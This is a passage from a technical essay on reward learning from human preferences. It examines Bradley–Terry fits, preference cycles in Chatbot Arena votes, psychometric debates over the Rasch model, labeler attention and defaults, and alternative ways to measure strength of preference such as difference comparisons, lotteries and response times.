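$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

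which is zero when q equals p and grows as the prediction gets worse. The training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average of this distance over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some scores fit every frequency, the average can reach zero and the model recovers the frequencies. Otherwise, the model makes larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the pairs that labelers saw most often count most.

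Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry frequencies so that no scores could fit them exactly, but kept the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. With 128 comparisons, the average error in the predicted frequencies was 6.9 percentage points for the original data and 10.2 points for the altered data. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors fell to 2.8 and 6.6 points, and the learned scores came close to that model's scores in both cases. More data could not remove all of the error for the altered data, because no scores fit those frequencies.

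They also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees scores exist. Suppose that for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one source and the rejected response from another, independently of each other. For instance, a developer might skip human labelers and always mark a strong model's response as chosen and a weak model's as rejected. Say the strong model writes the plain answer 60 percent of the time and the gentle one 30 percent, while the weak model writes them 20 and 30 percent of the time. Then the data contain "plain over gentle" with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and "gentle over plain" with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the plain answer wins 75 percent of the comparisons between the two. In general, a response's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to produce it than the second.

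Conversely, for any frequencies that fit a Bradley–Terry model, some pair of independent sources would produce the same frequencies. Pukdee and colleagues suggest using this result as a diagnostic. If someone wrote each chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two responses are far from independent, and the model may be a poor fit. But a perfect fit is not by itself evidence about human values. In the example of the strong and weak models, the data satisfy the cycle condition exactly, although no person compared anything and the scores measure only which model tends to write which text.

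### A reversed ranking

The closest Bradley–Terry model can rank two options in the wrong order even when every majority agrees with the correct order. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. The log odds of being chosen are e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C, where e is a small positive number. Xing derives these numbers from a model in which people pay more attention to some differences than to others, but the wrong ranking depends only on the choice frequencies.

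Around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, the log odds sum to e + 5e − e = 5e, so no scores fit. When frequencies are close to 50 percent, the logistic curve is almost straight, and the fit is nearly the same as weighted least squares on the log odds. If labelers compare the three pairs equally often and C has a score of 0, the fit minimizes

$$(r_A-r_B-e)^2+(r_A-e)^2+(r_B-5e)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2r_A-r_B=2e$ and $2r_B-r_A=4e$, so A scores 8e/3 and B scores 10e/3. B ranks above A, although A wins a majority against each of the others. The fit divides the excess of 5e equally among the three pairs, so each predicted log odds is off by 5e/3, which is enough to reverse A's narrow majority over B.

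The reversal also occurs when e is larger. When e is 0.4, people choose A over B and A over C 60 percent of the time, and B over C 88 percent. The exact Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11, so it predicts that B beats A 53 percent of the time. When labelers compare all pairs equally often, the fit matches each option's overall win rate. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, while B wins 64 percent because it usually beats C.

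The result depends on how often the developer has labelers compare each pair. For small e, if they compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the error on that pair shrinks enough for A to rank first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) avoids this dependence by fitting scores to the log odds with least squares, giving every pair equal weight. However, these scores still put B above A in Xing's example.

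### Cycles in chatbot votes

Xing tested the cycle condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two chatbots. The data set contained 57,477 comparisons among 64 chatbots. Xing removed ties, which made up 31 percent of the votes, kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, and used the largest group of chatbots that these pairs connected. This left 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots, whose 74 pairs formed 43 independent cycles.

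The analysis split the observed log odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2 percent of the total squared log odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. Some cyclic variation would appear by chance even if the Bradley–Terry model were true. To estimate how much, Xing fitted the model and used it to simulate 2,000 datasets, each with the same number of votes for each pair as in the observed data. The cyclic share averaged 2.5 percent in the simulations, and the probability of a share at least as large as the observed one was 0.008.

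This is good evidence against exact Bradley–Terry scores for these votes, though it depends somewhat on the choice of analysis. Requiring 50 votes per pair gave a probability of 0.046, and requiring 200 gave 0.008. Counting each tie as half a win for each side raised the probability to 0.06, and the result was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. The test rejects the scores and the logistic link together, so it doesn't rule out a difference scale with another link. The votes also combine many prompts and many voters, and pooling either can create cycles that no individual's choices contain.

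Ignoring the cycles made predictions only slightly worse on average. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed frequencies, or about 0.0013 bits after correcting for sampling noise. For pairs near 50 percent, the latter corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted frequency. A developer who wants to predict votes, or to separate strong chatbots from weak ones, loses very little by using a single score.

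A small average loss does not guarantee the right order among close competitors. In Xing's three-option example, setting e to 0.08 gives a loss of about 0.003 bits per comparison, close to the uncorrected loss in the Arena data. B still outranks A, even though people choose A over B 52 percent of the time. Whether this mistake matters depends on whether such a nearly even split means that the options are almost equally good. Policy training could also make the loss larger than the average suggests, because it favors the responses with the highest scores, and those scores may be wrong.

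### Richer representations and hidden cycles

A reward model computes its score from a list of numerical features, called its representation, so two responses with identical features must receive the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that the choice of features affects which cycles the model encounters.

In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability two thirds, like the professor's three meeting places. The responses differ in two yes-or-no features. The first has only feature one, the second has only feature two, and the third has both. A model that uses only feature one can't distinguish the first response from the third, so it has to predict 50 percent for that pair, although the third response actually wins two thirds of the time. The second response wins one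 third of its comparisons with the first and two thirds of its comparisons with the third, so it wins half the time against the two combined, and the cycle disappears from the model's data. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but the log odds around the cycle sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, so no scores fit.

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a model that knew the choice frequencies exactly, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses with the same features as identical. The agreement cost comes from frequencies that no set of scores can fit, even after those responses are merged. Adding features never increases the embedding loss, provided the new representation keeps all the old distinctions. But it can reveal cycles that the coarser features had averaged away, which raises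 the agreement cost. They prove a lower bound on the loss that reflects both effects, and a similar result for direct preference optimization.

They measured both parts on synthetic data and three real data sets, which contained joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As the number of features increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

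That last finding does not show that cycles make richer features harmful. A model with more features can always ignore the extra ones and give the same scores, so with unlimited data and exact fitting, adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss. In the three-response example, the best model predicts 50 percent for every pair with either set of features, so the total loss is the same. The increases in the experiments therefore probably come from how the team built the features or fitted the scores. The example does show that a better representation cannot remove the error a cycle causes. With one feature, the error looks like a failure to distinguish responses, which a larger network might correct. The same error remains with both features because no single score fits the people's choices.

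## Whether score gaps measure strength of preference

Suppose a Bradley–Terry model fits a labeler's choices perfectly, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for responses A, B and C. The labeler then chooses A over B 88 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time. The gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, so the log odds are twice as large. But the labeler may not think that A's advantage over B is twice as great as B's over C. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a larger gap as making a preference more reliable, and a person can reliably choose an option that they consider only slightly better.

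Whether score gaps measure strength of preference matters for policy training. Under these scores, a coin toss between A and C has a higher average score than always giving B. But if the labeler thinks B is almost as good as A and far better than C, always giving B is the better policy.

### Errors as a measure of difference

The case for reading score gaps as strength of preference comes from the study of sensation. Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics in the nineteenth century, measured differences between sensations by how well people could tell two stimuli apart. Thurstone later applied the idea to choices. On this view, the closer two options are, the more often people confuse them, so the rate of confusion indicates the distance between them.

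Suppose a kitchen scale's readings are each off by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 grams, and someone records only which of two parcels gave the higher reading. A parcel that is 5 grams heavier than another gives the higher reading 64 percent of the time, and one that is 10 grams heavier does so 76 percent of the time. Converting these percentages back through the normal curve gives 0.35 and 0.71, so the second weight difference is twice the first. This method recovers the ratio from these records alone because the errors have the same spread for every parcel.

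*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) gives another reason. It applies the Bradley–Terry model to options with several qualities, and assumes that each quality adds its own amount to an option's value. Differences in value then represent intensity of preference, so the paper describes it as reasonable that larger differences make choices more reliable. Additivity gives the differences a meaning, but the model must separately assume that choice frequencies depend on them in the same way for every pair.

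Doubts about such assumptions are almost as old as psychophysics. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, cites Johannes von Kries, who in 1882 questioned whether intensities of sensation differ quantitatively at all. Suppose a person distinguishes weights by their ratio, and so tells 200 grams from 100 as reliably as 400 from 200. A Bradley–Terry model can fit these choices perfectly with equal gaps between the three weights, although the second difference in grams is twice the first. Fechner would conclude that the two steps feel equally large, but the choices would be the same if the second step felt twice as large and the errors were twice as large too. No instrument measures the sensation, or the value of a chatbot's answer, as a balance measures grams.

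### Spelling mistakes and medical errors

Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which the reliability of a preference clearly differs from its strength. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Labelers almost unanimously choose the better response in both pairs. If they do so 99 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 99, or about 4.6, for both pairs. Correcting the spelling then raises the reward as much as correcting the health advice.

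Thurstone's account of noise explains how this can happen. Two texts that differ by one word share almost everything else that might sway a labeler, such as tone and length. A labeler's mood shifts the judgment of both texts in the same direction, so most of the noise cancels in the comparison, and even a tiny difference in value can decide the choice almost every time. A value difference of 0.1 produces the same choice frequency, 99.4 percent, when the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.04 as a difference of 10 does when the standard deviation is 4.

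A perfect fit does not rule this out. The two pairs answer different prompts, so no chain of comparisons connects the spelling mistake to the medical error. The noise can be small for one prompt and large for the other while the model still fits both well. Unequal noise is easier to detect among responses to the same prompt, because comparisons with a third response may reveal it.

Whitfill and Slocum also compared fitted gaps with the amounts labelers said they would pay for an improvement. A model trained on such amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This suggests that the choice-based gaps missed much of the variation in strength of preference, although the first model had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of answer it was tested on.

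### Steady and unsteady judges

Even when the noise is the same for every pair, its size affects the scores. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the values that a person places on two options, and let c be the person's consistency, which is high when there is little noise. A common form of the model is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(v_A-v_B)}}.$$

How often a person chooses A depends only on the product of their consistency, c, and the value difference, so the fitted score is c times the value. Someone with a consistency of 2 and a value difference of 1 chooses A 88 percent of the time, as does someone with a consistency of 1 and a value difference of 2. Both get a score gap of 2, so the more consistent person appears to care more than they do.

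In an experiment where the true differences were known, Xing measured how much consistency can vary between people. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one whose angle was closer to a target. A one-step difference in accuracy raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least consistent participant and 2.70 for the most consistent, so they would choose correctly about 61 and 94 percent of the time at that difference. If the bars had been chatbot responses and the true differences had been unknown, the most consistent participant's preferences would have seemed six times as strong as the least consistent participant's. The task tested perception rather than values, so the factor of six may not carry over to preference labels.

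If a judge's consistency, c, is the same for two score gaps, it sets only their unit and doesn't affect their ratio. The ratio can mislead when a developer compares gaps from different people, or from subjects that one person judges with different consistency. A doctor may judge medical answers steadily and poems erratically, and the fitted scores would exaggerate the importance of the medical answers relative to the poems.

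In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) encountered a related problem when fitting a separate reward to each user. They point out that binary comparisons lack information about the scale of rewards, so the learned scales can differ greatly between users and disrupt training. They therefore keep every user's rewards within bounds, which makes training more stable but cannot show which users care more.

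### Removing the error

If the size of a gap comes from errors, better judgment should eventually make it unmeasurable. Suppose the values of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, as in the opening example, and the labeler's consistency rises from 1 to 5. The labeler then chooses A over B 99.995 percent of the time, up from 88 percent, and B over C 99.3 percent of the time, up from 73 percent. In 1,000 comparisons of each pair, a developer would expect about seven errors between B and C and probably none between A and B. If the labeler makes no errors, both frequencies are 100 percent and both log odds are infinite, so any values in the same order would produce the same data.

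Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, makes this argument about psychological tests. His criticism covers the Rasch model, in which the log odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is Bradley and Terry's formula with a person and a question in place of two options. Without random error, a correct answer would show only that the person's ability is at least as great as the question's difficulty. Michell concludes that all the information beyond order comes from the assumed distribution of the errors, the part of the model psychologists know least about.

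Without error, the Rasch model becomes the Guttman model, in which everyone passes all questions below their ability and fails all those above it. This reduces an interval scale to an ordinal one. Critics call this the Rasch paradox, because eliminating error ought to improve a measurement.

### The dispute over the Rasch model

Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, argued that the Rasch model yields an interval scale. Conjoint measurement can derive such a scale from order alone when two factors, here ability and the easiness of a question, combine by addition. The team tested this on records of 490 released prisoners, treating nine yes-or-no facts about each as test questions, and on an intelligence test taken by 1,094 Danish military recruits. They compared the Rasch scores with those from a program that did not assume the logistic formula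 and instead searched for any increasing transformation of the success rates that would make the two factors add.

The two methods gave scores with correlations of at least 0.985 in both data sets. Additivity requires the order of the success rates to meet what are called cancellation conditions. In the stricter version of the team's test, 24 percent of the testable cases in the prisoner data violated these conditions, compared with 11 percent in the recruit data. The two methods agreed closely even where additivity fitted poorly, so their agreement is weak evidence of an additive scale. The success rates also came from people who sometimes pass hard questions and fail easy ones, so the scores still depended on error even without the logistic formula.

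Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) argue in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* that any realistic model must include errors, because few if any psychological tests satisfy the Guttman model. They add that researchers routinely test Rasch-type models and reject those that fit badly. Such a test can examine the hypothesis that ability is a quantity only together with other hypotheses, such as the shape of the curve and that the answers depend on only one ability. They consider this normal in science, where researchers often postulate something unobservable and test its consequences.

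Michell replies that a joint test counts only if researchers are willing to blame any of the hypotheses when it fails. The textbooks he examined considered many reasons for a poor fit, but never that the attribute might not be a quantity. He also argues that a good fit proves little. In an earlier experiment, he wrote attitude statements whose meanings were only ordered, and the responses fitted a stricter, error-free model almost perfectly. *The EFPA Test-Review Model* (Barrett, 2017) cites a demonstration that random coin tosses fit the Rasch model. They fit because the model predicts a 50 percent chance of a correct answer whenever a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, and it can set all the abilities and difficulties equal.

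Klaas Sijtsma, another psychometrician, denied that there is a paradox. He argues that the Guttman model simply ignores information about the distance between ability and difficulty. Heene (2013) quotes this argument in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology* and objects that it assumes such distances exist, which is the point in dispute. Michell (2014) also maintains that the paradox is genuine, in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*.

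In the kitchen scale example, both sides seem partly right. If the scale had no errors, a record of which parcel read heavier would give only their order. With random errors of constant spread, how often one parcel reads heavier also depends on the difference in weight, so a noisier scale can reveal more. But this inference is sound because we know independently that parcels have weights and that the errors have the same spread. Preferences may still have strength, but the vanishing-error argument shows that choice frequencies reveal it only if the errors are related to it in a known way.

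Heine and Heene's *Measurement and Mind* (2024) applies this distinction to the mathematical proof that Rasch scores form an interval scale. The proof concerns the numbers in the model and does not establish that the ability they are meant to measure has the same structure. The paper illustrates this with a blood test in which sediment height rises with the severity of a disease. One drug lowers the sediment from 75 to 60 millimeters and another lowers it from 65 to 55. The first drug produces the larger drop but is not necessarily more effective, because equal changes in height need not mean equal changes in severity.

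Psychometricians still disagree about this. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) concedes that a good fit does not automatically give a conjoint scale, but argues that it could in principle, depending on what counts as an observable relation. More recently, *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* describes the Rasch model as a possible way to get interval scores. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* agrees with the critics. Developers who use reward learning have the same practical problem under either view, because they have no independent evidence that labelers' errors are equally large for every pair.

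### Value, attention and default tendencies

Xing's model shows what happens when they are not. It starts from the theory of rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of choosing the better option against the cost of finding out which is better. If each unit of information costs κ, the best strategy makes the log odds of a choice equal to a default term plus the difference in value divided by κ. Expensive information therefore weakens the effect of a value difference. Xing uses this result to motivate a simpler assumption about labels:

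$$\ell=\eta+\beta\Delta.$$

Here ℓ is the log odds of choosing the first response over the second. The true value difference, Δ, is the difference the labeler would find after considering all relevant information. Attention, β, is how much that difference affects the choice, and is never negative. The default tendency, η, covers influences that do not depend on the value difference, such as response order or eye-catching formatting. Δ, β and η can all vary from pair to pair.

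Suppose labelers choose the first response 77 percent of the time, so the log odds are 1.2. Each row of this table gives an explanation that fits that frequency exactly.

| Default tendency | Attention | True value difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 0 | Any number |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | −2 |

In the last row, the second response is better, but a strong default leads most labelers to choose the first. More labels would make the estimate of 1.2 more precise but would not favor any row. The same holds for any set of pairs, because a developer can pick any values and any levels of attention, and then set each pair's default to $\ell-\beta\Delta$. Better statistical methods and larger reward models do not help, because every explanation gives the data the same probability.

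Ruling out defaults makes it possible to recover the direction of each preference but not its strength. If η is zero and the labeler pays some attention, the response chosen more often is the better one. However, the difference in value Δ can be any positive number, because attention of $\ell/\Delta$ produces the same log odds ℓ. In the opening example, the log odds are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Values of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C explain them if attention is 1 for every pair. Values of 101, 1 and 0 explain them equally well if attention is 0.02 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and about 0.03 for A and C. Without a restriction on attention, exact choice frequencies determine only the order of the values, even when a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly.

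### Two meanings of an even split

If labelers split evenly between two responses, a Bradley–Terry model gives the responses the same score. In Xing's model, an even split can also mean that labelers did not notice a large difference. Suppose two answers about the mole are equally fluent, but one omits a warning sign, and only a doctor would notice the omission. Labelers without medical training have no reason to favor either answer, so attention β is zero and they split evenly, however important the omission is. A default can also produce an even split when labelers do notice the difference. If the value difference is 2, attention is 0.5 and the default is −1, the log odds are 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0.

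Si similarly distinguishes options that are close in value from options that are difficult to compare, and notes that mistakes can be far more serious in the second case. An even split in pooled labels may also arise because people have different tastes.

The distinction affects which labels a developer should buy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label provides the most information about the score gap when the choice is close to even, which is a reason to collect more labels on such pairs. But if the choice is even because nobody noticed the difference, each new label is random and provides no information about value. Giving labelers more time or expert help could then help more than any number of extra labels.

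Evidence of how much attention varies in practice is limited. Xing looked for cycles in the log odds of Chatbot Arena votes, which unequal attention can produce. The cyclic share was 8.1 percent for coding prompts, compared with about 4.5 percent expected by chance, and 4.1 percent for creative prompts, compared with 2.9 percent. Mathematical prompts showed no excess. The coding result fits the idea that code takes effort to judge, but it was not statistically significant, and mathematical answers presumably take effort to judge too.

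### The number of labels needed

Low attention increases the number of labels a developer needs, even when the level of attention is known and there are no defaults. Suppose the developer wants to know only which response is better, and the true difference is either δ or −δ. When βδ is small, labelers choose the better response with a frequency of about $1/2+\beta\delta/4$. With n labels, the standard error of the observed frequency is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so the excess over one half is larger than the standard error only if n exceeds $4/(\beta\delta)^2$.

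Xing proves that no method of analysis can escape this relationship. If the probability of naming the wrong response must be at most α, whichever response is better, then

$$n\ge\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}.$$

The proof compares the distribution of labels when the first response is better with the distribution when the second is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is at most $(\beta\delta)^2/2$ for one label and adds up across independent labels, so it is at most $n(\beta\delta)^2/2$ for n labels. Pinsker's inequality implies that a test with error probability at most α needs a total divergence of at least $2(1-2\alpha)^2$, so n must be at least $4(1-2\alpha)^2/(\beta\delta)^2$.

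When βδ is 0.1 and the error probability is 5 percent, the bound is 324 labels, and a majority vote would need about 1,080. Halving attention multiplies both numbers by about four. A value difference of 5 with attention of 0.02 requires as many labels as a difference of 0.1 with attention of 1, so a serious flaw that labelers barely notice can be as hard to detect as a trivial flaw that gets their full attention. As attention approaches zero, the required number of labels grows without limit.

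### Restrictions that restore identification

The fitted gaps measure true value differences if attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults. The log odds then equal βΔ with a single β, so the Bradley–Terry scores are β times the values, plus an arbitrary constant. A gap of 2 therefore means twice as large a difference in value as a gap of 1. Attention need not be high, because a lower β changes only the unit.

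Some defaults can distort the scores without making the fit worse. Suppose each response has an appeal separate from its value, and the default for a pair is the difference between the two appeals. With attention of 1, Xing's model then gives each response a score equal to its value plus its appeal. If the plain answer about the mole has a value of 2 and an appeal of 0, and the gentle answer has a value of 1 and an appeal of 3, their scores are 2 and 4. The gentle answer wins 88 percent of the time, and the model fits perfectly even though it gives the worse answer the higher score.

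Developers can remove some defaults through the way they present comparisons. If a tendency to choose the response on the left adds a fixed amount to that response's log odds of being chosen, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log odds cancels the effect. Swapping the order does not cancel the effects of length, formatting or a confident tone, because these stay with the response when its position changes.

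Equal attention is harder to ensure, and it has to hold across prompts as well as within them. If labelers are equally attentive to every pair on one prompt but less attentive on another, the scores within each prompt still measure value differences, but in different units. The model can then fit every choice and still be wrong about whether a medical correction on one prompt outweighs a stylistic loss on another. Separating attention from value requires either an assumption about the labelers or other evidence, such as response times, choices between lotteries or direct judgments of differences.

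## Questions that measure strength of preference

Suppose a labeler ranks the plain answer about the mole first, the gentle answer second, and an answer that advises waiting a month last. The ranking does not show whether the gentle answer is better than a coin toss between the other two. If the plain answer scores 1 and the advice to wait scores 0, the gentle answer is better than the coin toss only if it scores more than 0.5.

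The developer can learn about strength of preference by asking the labeler which improvement is bigger: replacing the advice to wait with the gentle answer, or replacing the gentle answer with the plain one. If the labeler picks the first, the gentle answer scores more than 0.5 on a scale where the advice to wait scores 0 and the plain answer scores 1. The reply is still one bit, the same as when the labeler chooses between two answers.

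### Comparing differences

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, give conditions under which replies to such questions determine an interval scale. Their theory uses the ordinary preference relation and a second relation that holds when the difference between x and y is no larger than the difference between z and w. They call a set of options a difference structure if the two relations satisfy eleven axioms.

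Four axioms require both relations to be complete and transitive. Two more require that the size of a difference does not depend on its direction, and that replacing an option with an equally good one does not change it. Another requires that if y lies between x and z, the difference between x and y is smaller than the difference between x and z. Another requires that if each of two adjacent differences is no larger than the corresponding difference in a second adjacent pair, the first pair's total is no larger than the second's.

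The last three axioms require a rich supply of options. Every two options must have a midpoint. If one difference is larger than another, it must be possible to shrink the larger one slightly, by replacing one of its two options, without making it smaller than the other. Finally, dividing any difference into enough equal steps must make each step as small as any other nonzero difference.

Suppes and Winet prove that in any difference structure, the options have scores u that match the preference order and satisfy

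$$|u(x)-u(y)|\le|u(z)-u(w)|$$

exactly when the difference between x and y is no larger than the difference between z and w. The scores are unique apart from their zero and unit. Midpoints explain why. If the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, their midpoint must score 0.5, because it divides the range into two equal differences. The next midpoints must score 0.25 and 0.75. Each further round halves the gaps, which confines every other option to an ever narrower range.

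A finite set of responses cannot contain a midpoint for every pair unless the responses are all equally good, so the labeler's replies only narrow the range of possible scores. One reply can show that the gentle answer scores above 0.5, but not whether it scores 0.51 or 0.99. If the developer finds a fourth answer that the labeler places exactly halfway between the best and the worst, the developer can use another question to learn whether the gentle answer scores above or below 0.75.

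A ranking settles some comparisons of differences. If A is better than B and B is better than C, replacing C with A is a bigger improvement than replacing B with A. *Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli, 2023) shows that the differences a ranking can order satisfy the standard axioms, except completeness and the requirement of a rich supply of options. But a ranking leaves many comparisons open. Six rankings of the four responses A, B, C and D place A above B and C above D. In two of them, one pair ranks between the two responses in the other, so the ranking shows that the outer pair has the bigger difference. In the other four, we need to ask another question to find out which difference is bigger.

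The axiom about adjacent differences can be tested. Suppose a labeler considers going from C to B a bigger improvement than going from F to E, and going from B to A a bigger improvement than going from E to D. Under the axiom, they must also consider going from C to A a bigger improvement than going from F to D. If they reliably deny this, no difference scale fits their answers. Baccelli quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who objected in 1938 that there is no reason in advance to expect preferences to obey this restriction.

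People answer such questions by introspection, without choosing anything. Suppes and Winet defend the use of introspection in welfare economics, but they also propose an experiment that uses choices. Someone who has a toaster and a waxer can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Their choice shows which trade is the bigger improvement, provided that the value of one appliance does not depend on owning another. Suppes and Winet also suggest comparing how much a person would pay for each improvement.

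### Ease and strength

*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) brings difference comparisons into reward learning. In its distinguishability query, a labeler sees two pairs of trajectories (records of an agent's behavior), indicates which pair is easier to distinguish, and then picks the better trajectory in that pair. Each query therefore gives one comparison of differences and one ordinary comparison, and the labeler never has to choose between the trajectories in the harder pair.

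Feng and colleagues also developed a way to choose queries by weighing how informative they are against how easy they are to answer. Their experiments on standard benchmarks suggest faster learning from less data and queries that are easier for people to use. The benefits were clearest in classical control tasks, where choosing well under uncertainty depends on strength of preference.

This approach uses ease of choosing as a measure of strength of preference, which can fail in the same way as choice frequencies. If labelers spot a spelling mistake more easily than dangerous medical advice, the fitted reward will increase more for correcting the spelling than for removing the advice.

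A human test in *DAPPER* (2025), a study of how robots learn skills from preferences, shows how much the ease of a comparison depends on similarity. The correct answer in each pair was the behavior closer to a target. Participants judged about 60 percent of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but could distinguish every pair once the behaviors were different enough. Ease of comparison and strength of preference may go together in a task like this, where a behavior's value depends only on its closeness to one target, but chatbot responses can differ in many ways that hardly affect their value.

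The uniqueness theorem cannot establish whether labelers' answers measure strength of preference or ease of judgment, because it applies to any relation that satisfies the axioms. If judgments of ease satisfy them, the result is an interval scale of ease. A developer could ask the same labelers which of two pairs is easier to judge and which contains the bigger improvement, then count how often the two answers differ.

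### Choices between lotteries

The developer can ask a labeler to choose between the gentle answer for certain and a lottery that gives the plain answer with probability p and the advice to wait otherwise. At some value of p, the break-even chance, the labeler finds the two options equally good. The plain answer is the best and scores 1, and the advice to wait is the worst and scores 0, so the lottery's average score is p. The gentle answer's score therefore equals the break-even chance.

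Ordinary binary comparisons can find this number quickly. Suppose the break-even chance is 0.7:

| Chance offered | Labeler's choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gentle answer | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | Lottery | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Gentle answer | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | Gentle answer | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

Each choice halves the range, so ten choices reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. Real labelers will be less exact, because they become unsure near the break-even chance. An early mistake also sends the search into the wrong half, so a developer would need to repeat some questions.

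John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem behind this method. It assumes that preferences between lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity means that whenever one option ranks between two others, a break-even chance exists. Independence means that mixing two lotteries, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery doesn't change the preference between them. If all four conditions hold, each option can be assigned a utility so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. These utilities are unique apart from their zero and unit, because once the best and worst options have utilities, the break-even chances determine all the others.

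Many people violate independence. In an example based on the work of the economist Maurice Allais, they prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million. The second choice implies the opposite. For someone who chooses this way, the measured utilities can depend on which lotteries the developer offers.

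Even when all the conditions hold, the utilities may combine strength of preference with attitude to risk. Suppose one labeler considers the gentle answer exactly halfway in value between the other two but dislikes risk, and their utility is the square root of the value. Their break-even chance is √0.5, or about 0.71. Another labeler is neutral about risk and places the gentle answer that same fraction of the way from the worst answer to the best. Both make the same choices between all lotteries over these answers, so those choices cannot show which labeler dislikes risk.

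One reply is that we can rank policies without separating strength of preference from attitude to risk. A policy that varies its answers is itself a lottery, and the utilities show which policy the labeler would choose, given their attitude to risk. This is persuasive for one user who will receive one answer, but less so for a policy that serves a million users. If each user has a 1 percent chance of getting bad advice, about 10,000 of them will almost certainly get it, and it is unclear why a labeler's dislike of gambling should affect how much that matters.

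Lottery choices also depend on how people perceive probabilities. Suppes and Winet describe a method, developed with the philosopher Donald Davidson, that uses only one chance event, which the person considers as likely as not. One gamble gives x if the event happens and w if it does not. The other gives z if it happens and y if it does not. The person should prefer the second gamble exactly when

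$$u(z)+u(y)>u(x)+u(w),\quad\text{or}\quad u(z)-u(w)>u(x)-u(y).$$

A binary choice between gambles therefore compares two differences in utility. The developer doesn't need to know how the person perceives other probabilities, but the utilities may still reflect the person's attitude to risk.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. In *Time will tell*, the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer use this pattern to weaken the usual assumptions about noise. Like Thurstone, they assume that people perceive values with random noise and choose the option that seems better. They also assume that people choose faster when the perceived difference is larger. The noise must average zero, but its distribution can differ between pairs.

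Under these assumptions, choice frequencies without response times do not even show which option a person prefers on average. In the economists' example, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 5 percent chance of 20. Their attitude to risk varies from moment to moment, and they take the certain payment 60 percent of the time. Yet the gamble has the higher average utility, because when they choose it, they prefer it more strongly than they prefer the certain payment when they choose that.

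The main theorem gives a condition that rules out such cases. If a person chooses A at least as often as B within every time limit, A is at least as good as B on average, whatever the noise. In the example, the fastest choices all favor the gamble, so the certain payment fails this condition even though the person chooses it more often overall.

Response times can also order preferences by strength if the noise is symmetric, although the theorem recovers only their direction. Suppose a labeler chooses A over B 80 percent of the time. The perceived difference is then below zero 20 percent of the time and, by symmetry, more than twice the true difference also 20 percent of the time. Because larger perceived differences produce faster choices, these are the fastest quarter of the choices for A. The slowest choice in that quarter is therefore made when the perceived difference is twice the true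 one, so a shorter response time for that choice indicates a larger true difference.

The economists use this result to infer preferences between options that nobody has compared, from comparisons of each with a third option. But the calculation works for any pair, so it can order all the measured differences, as a difference structure requires. With enough options, response times could therefore determine an interval scale even if some pairs are noisier than others.

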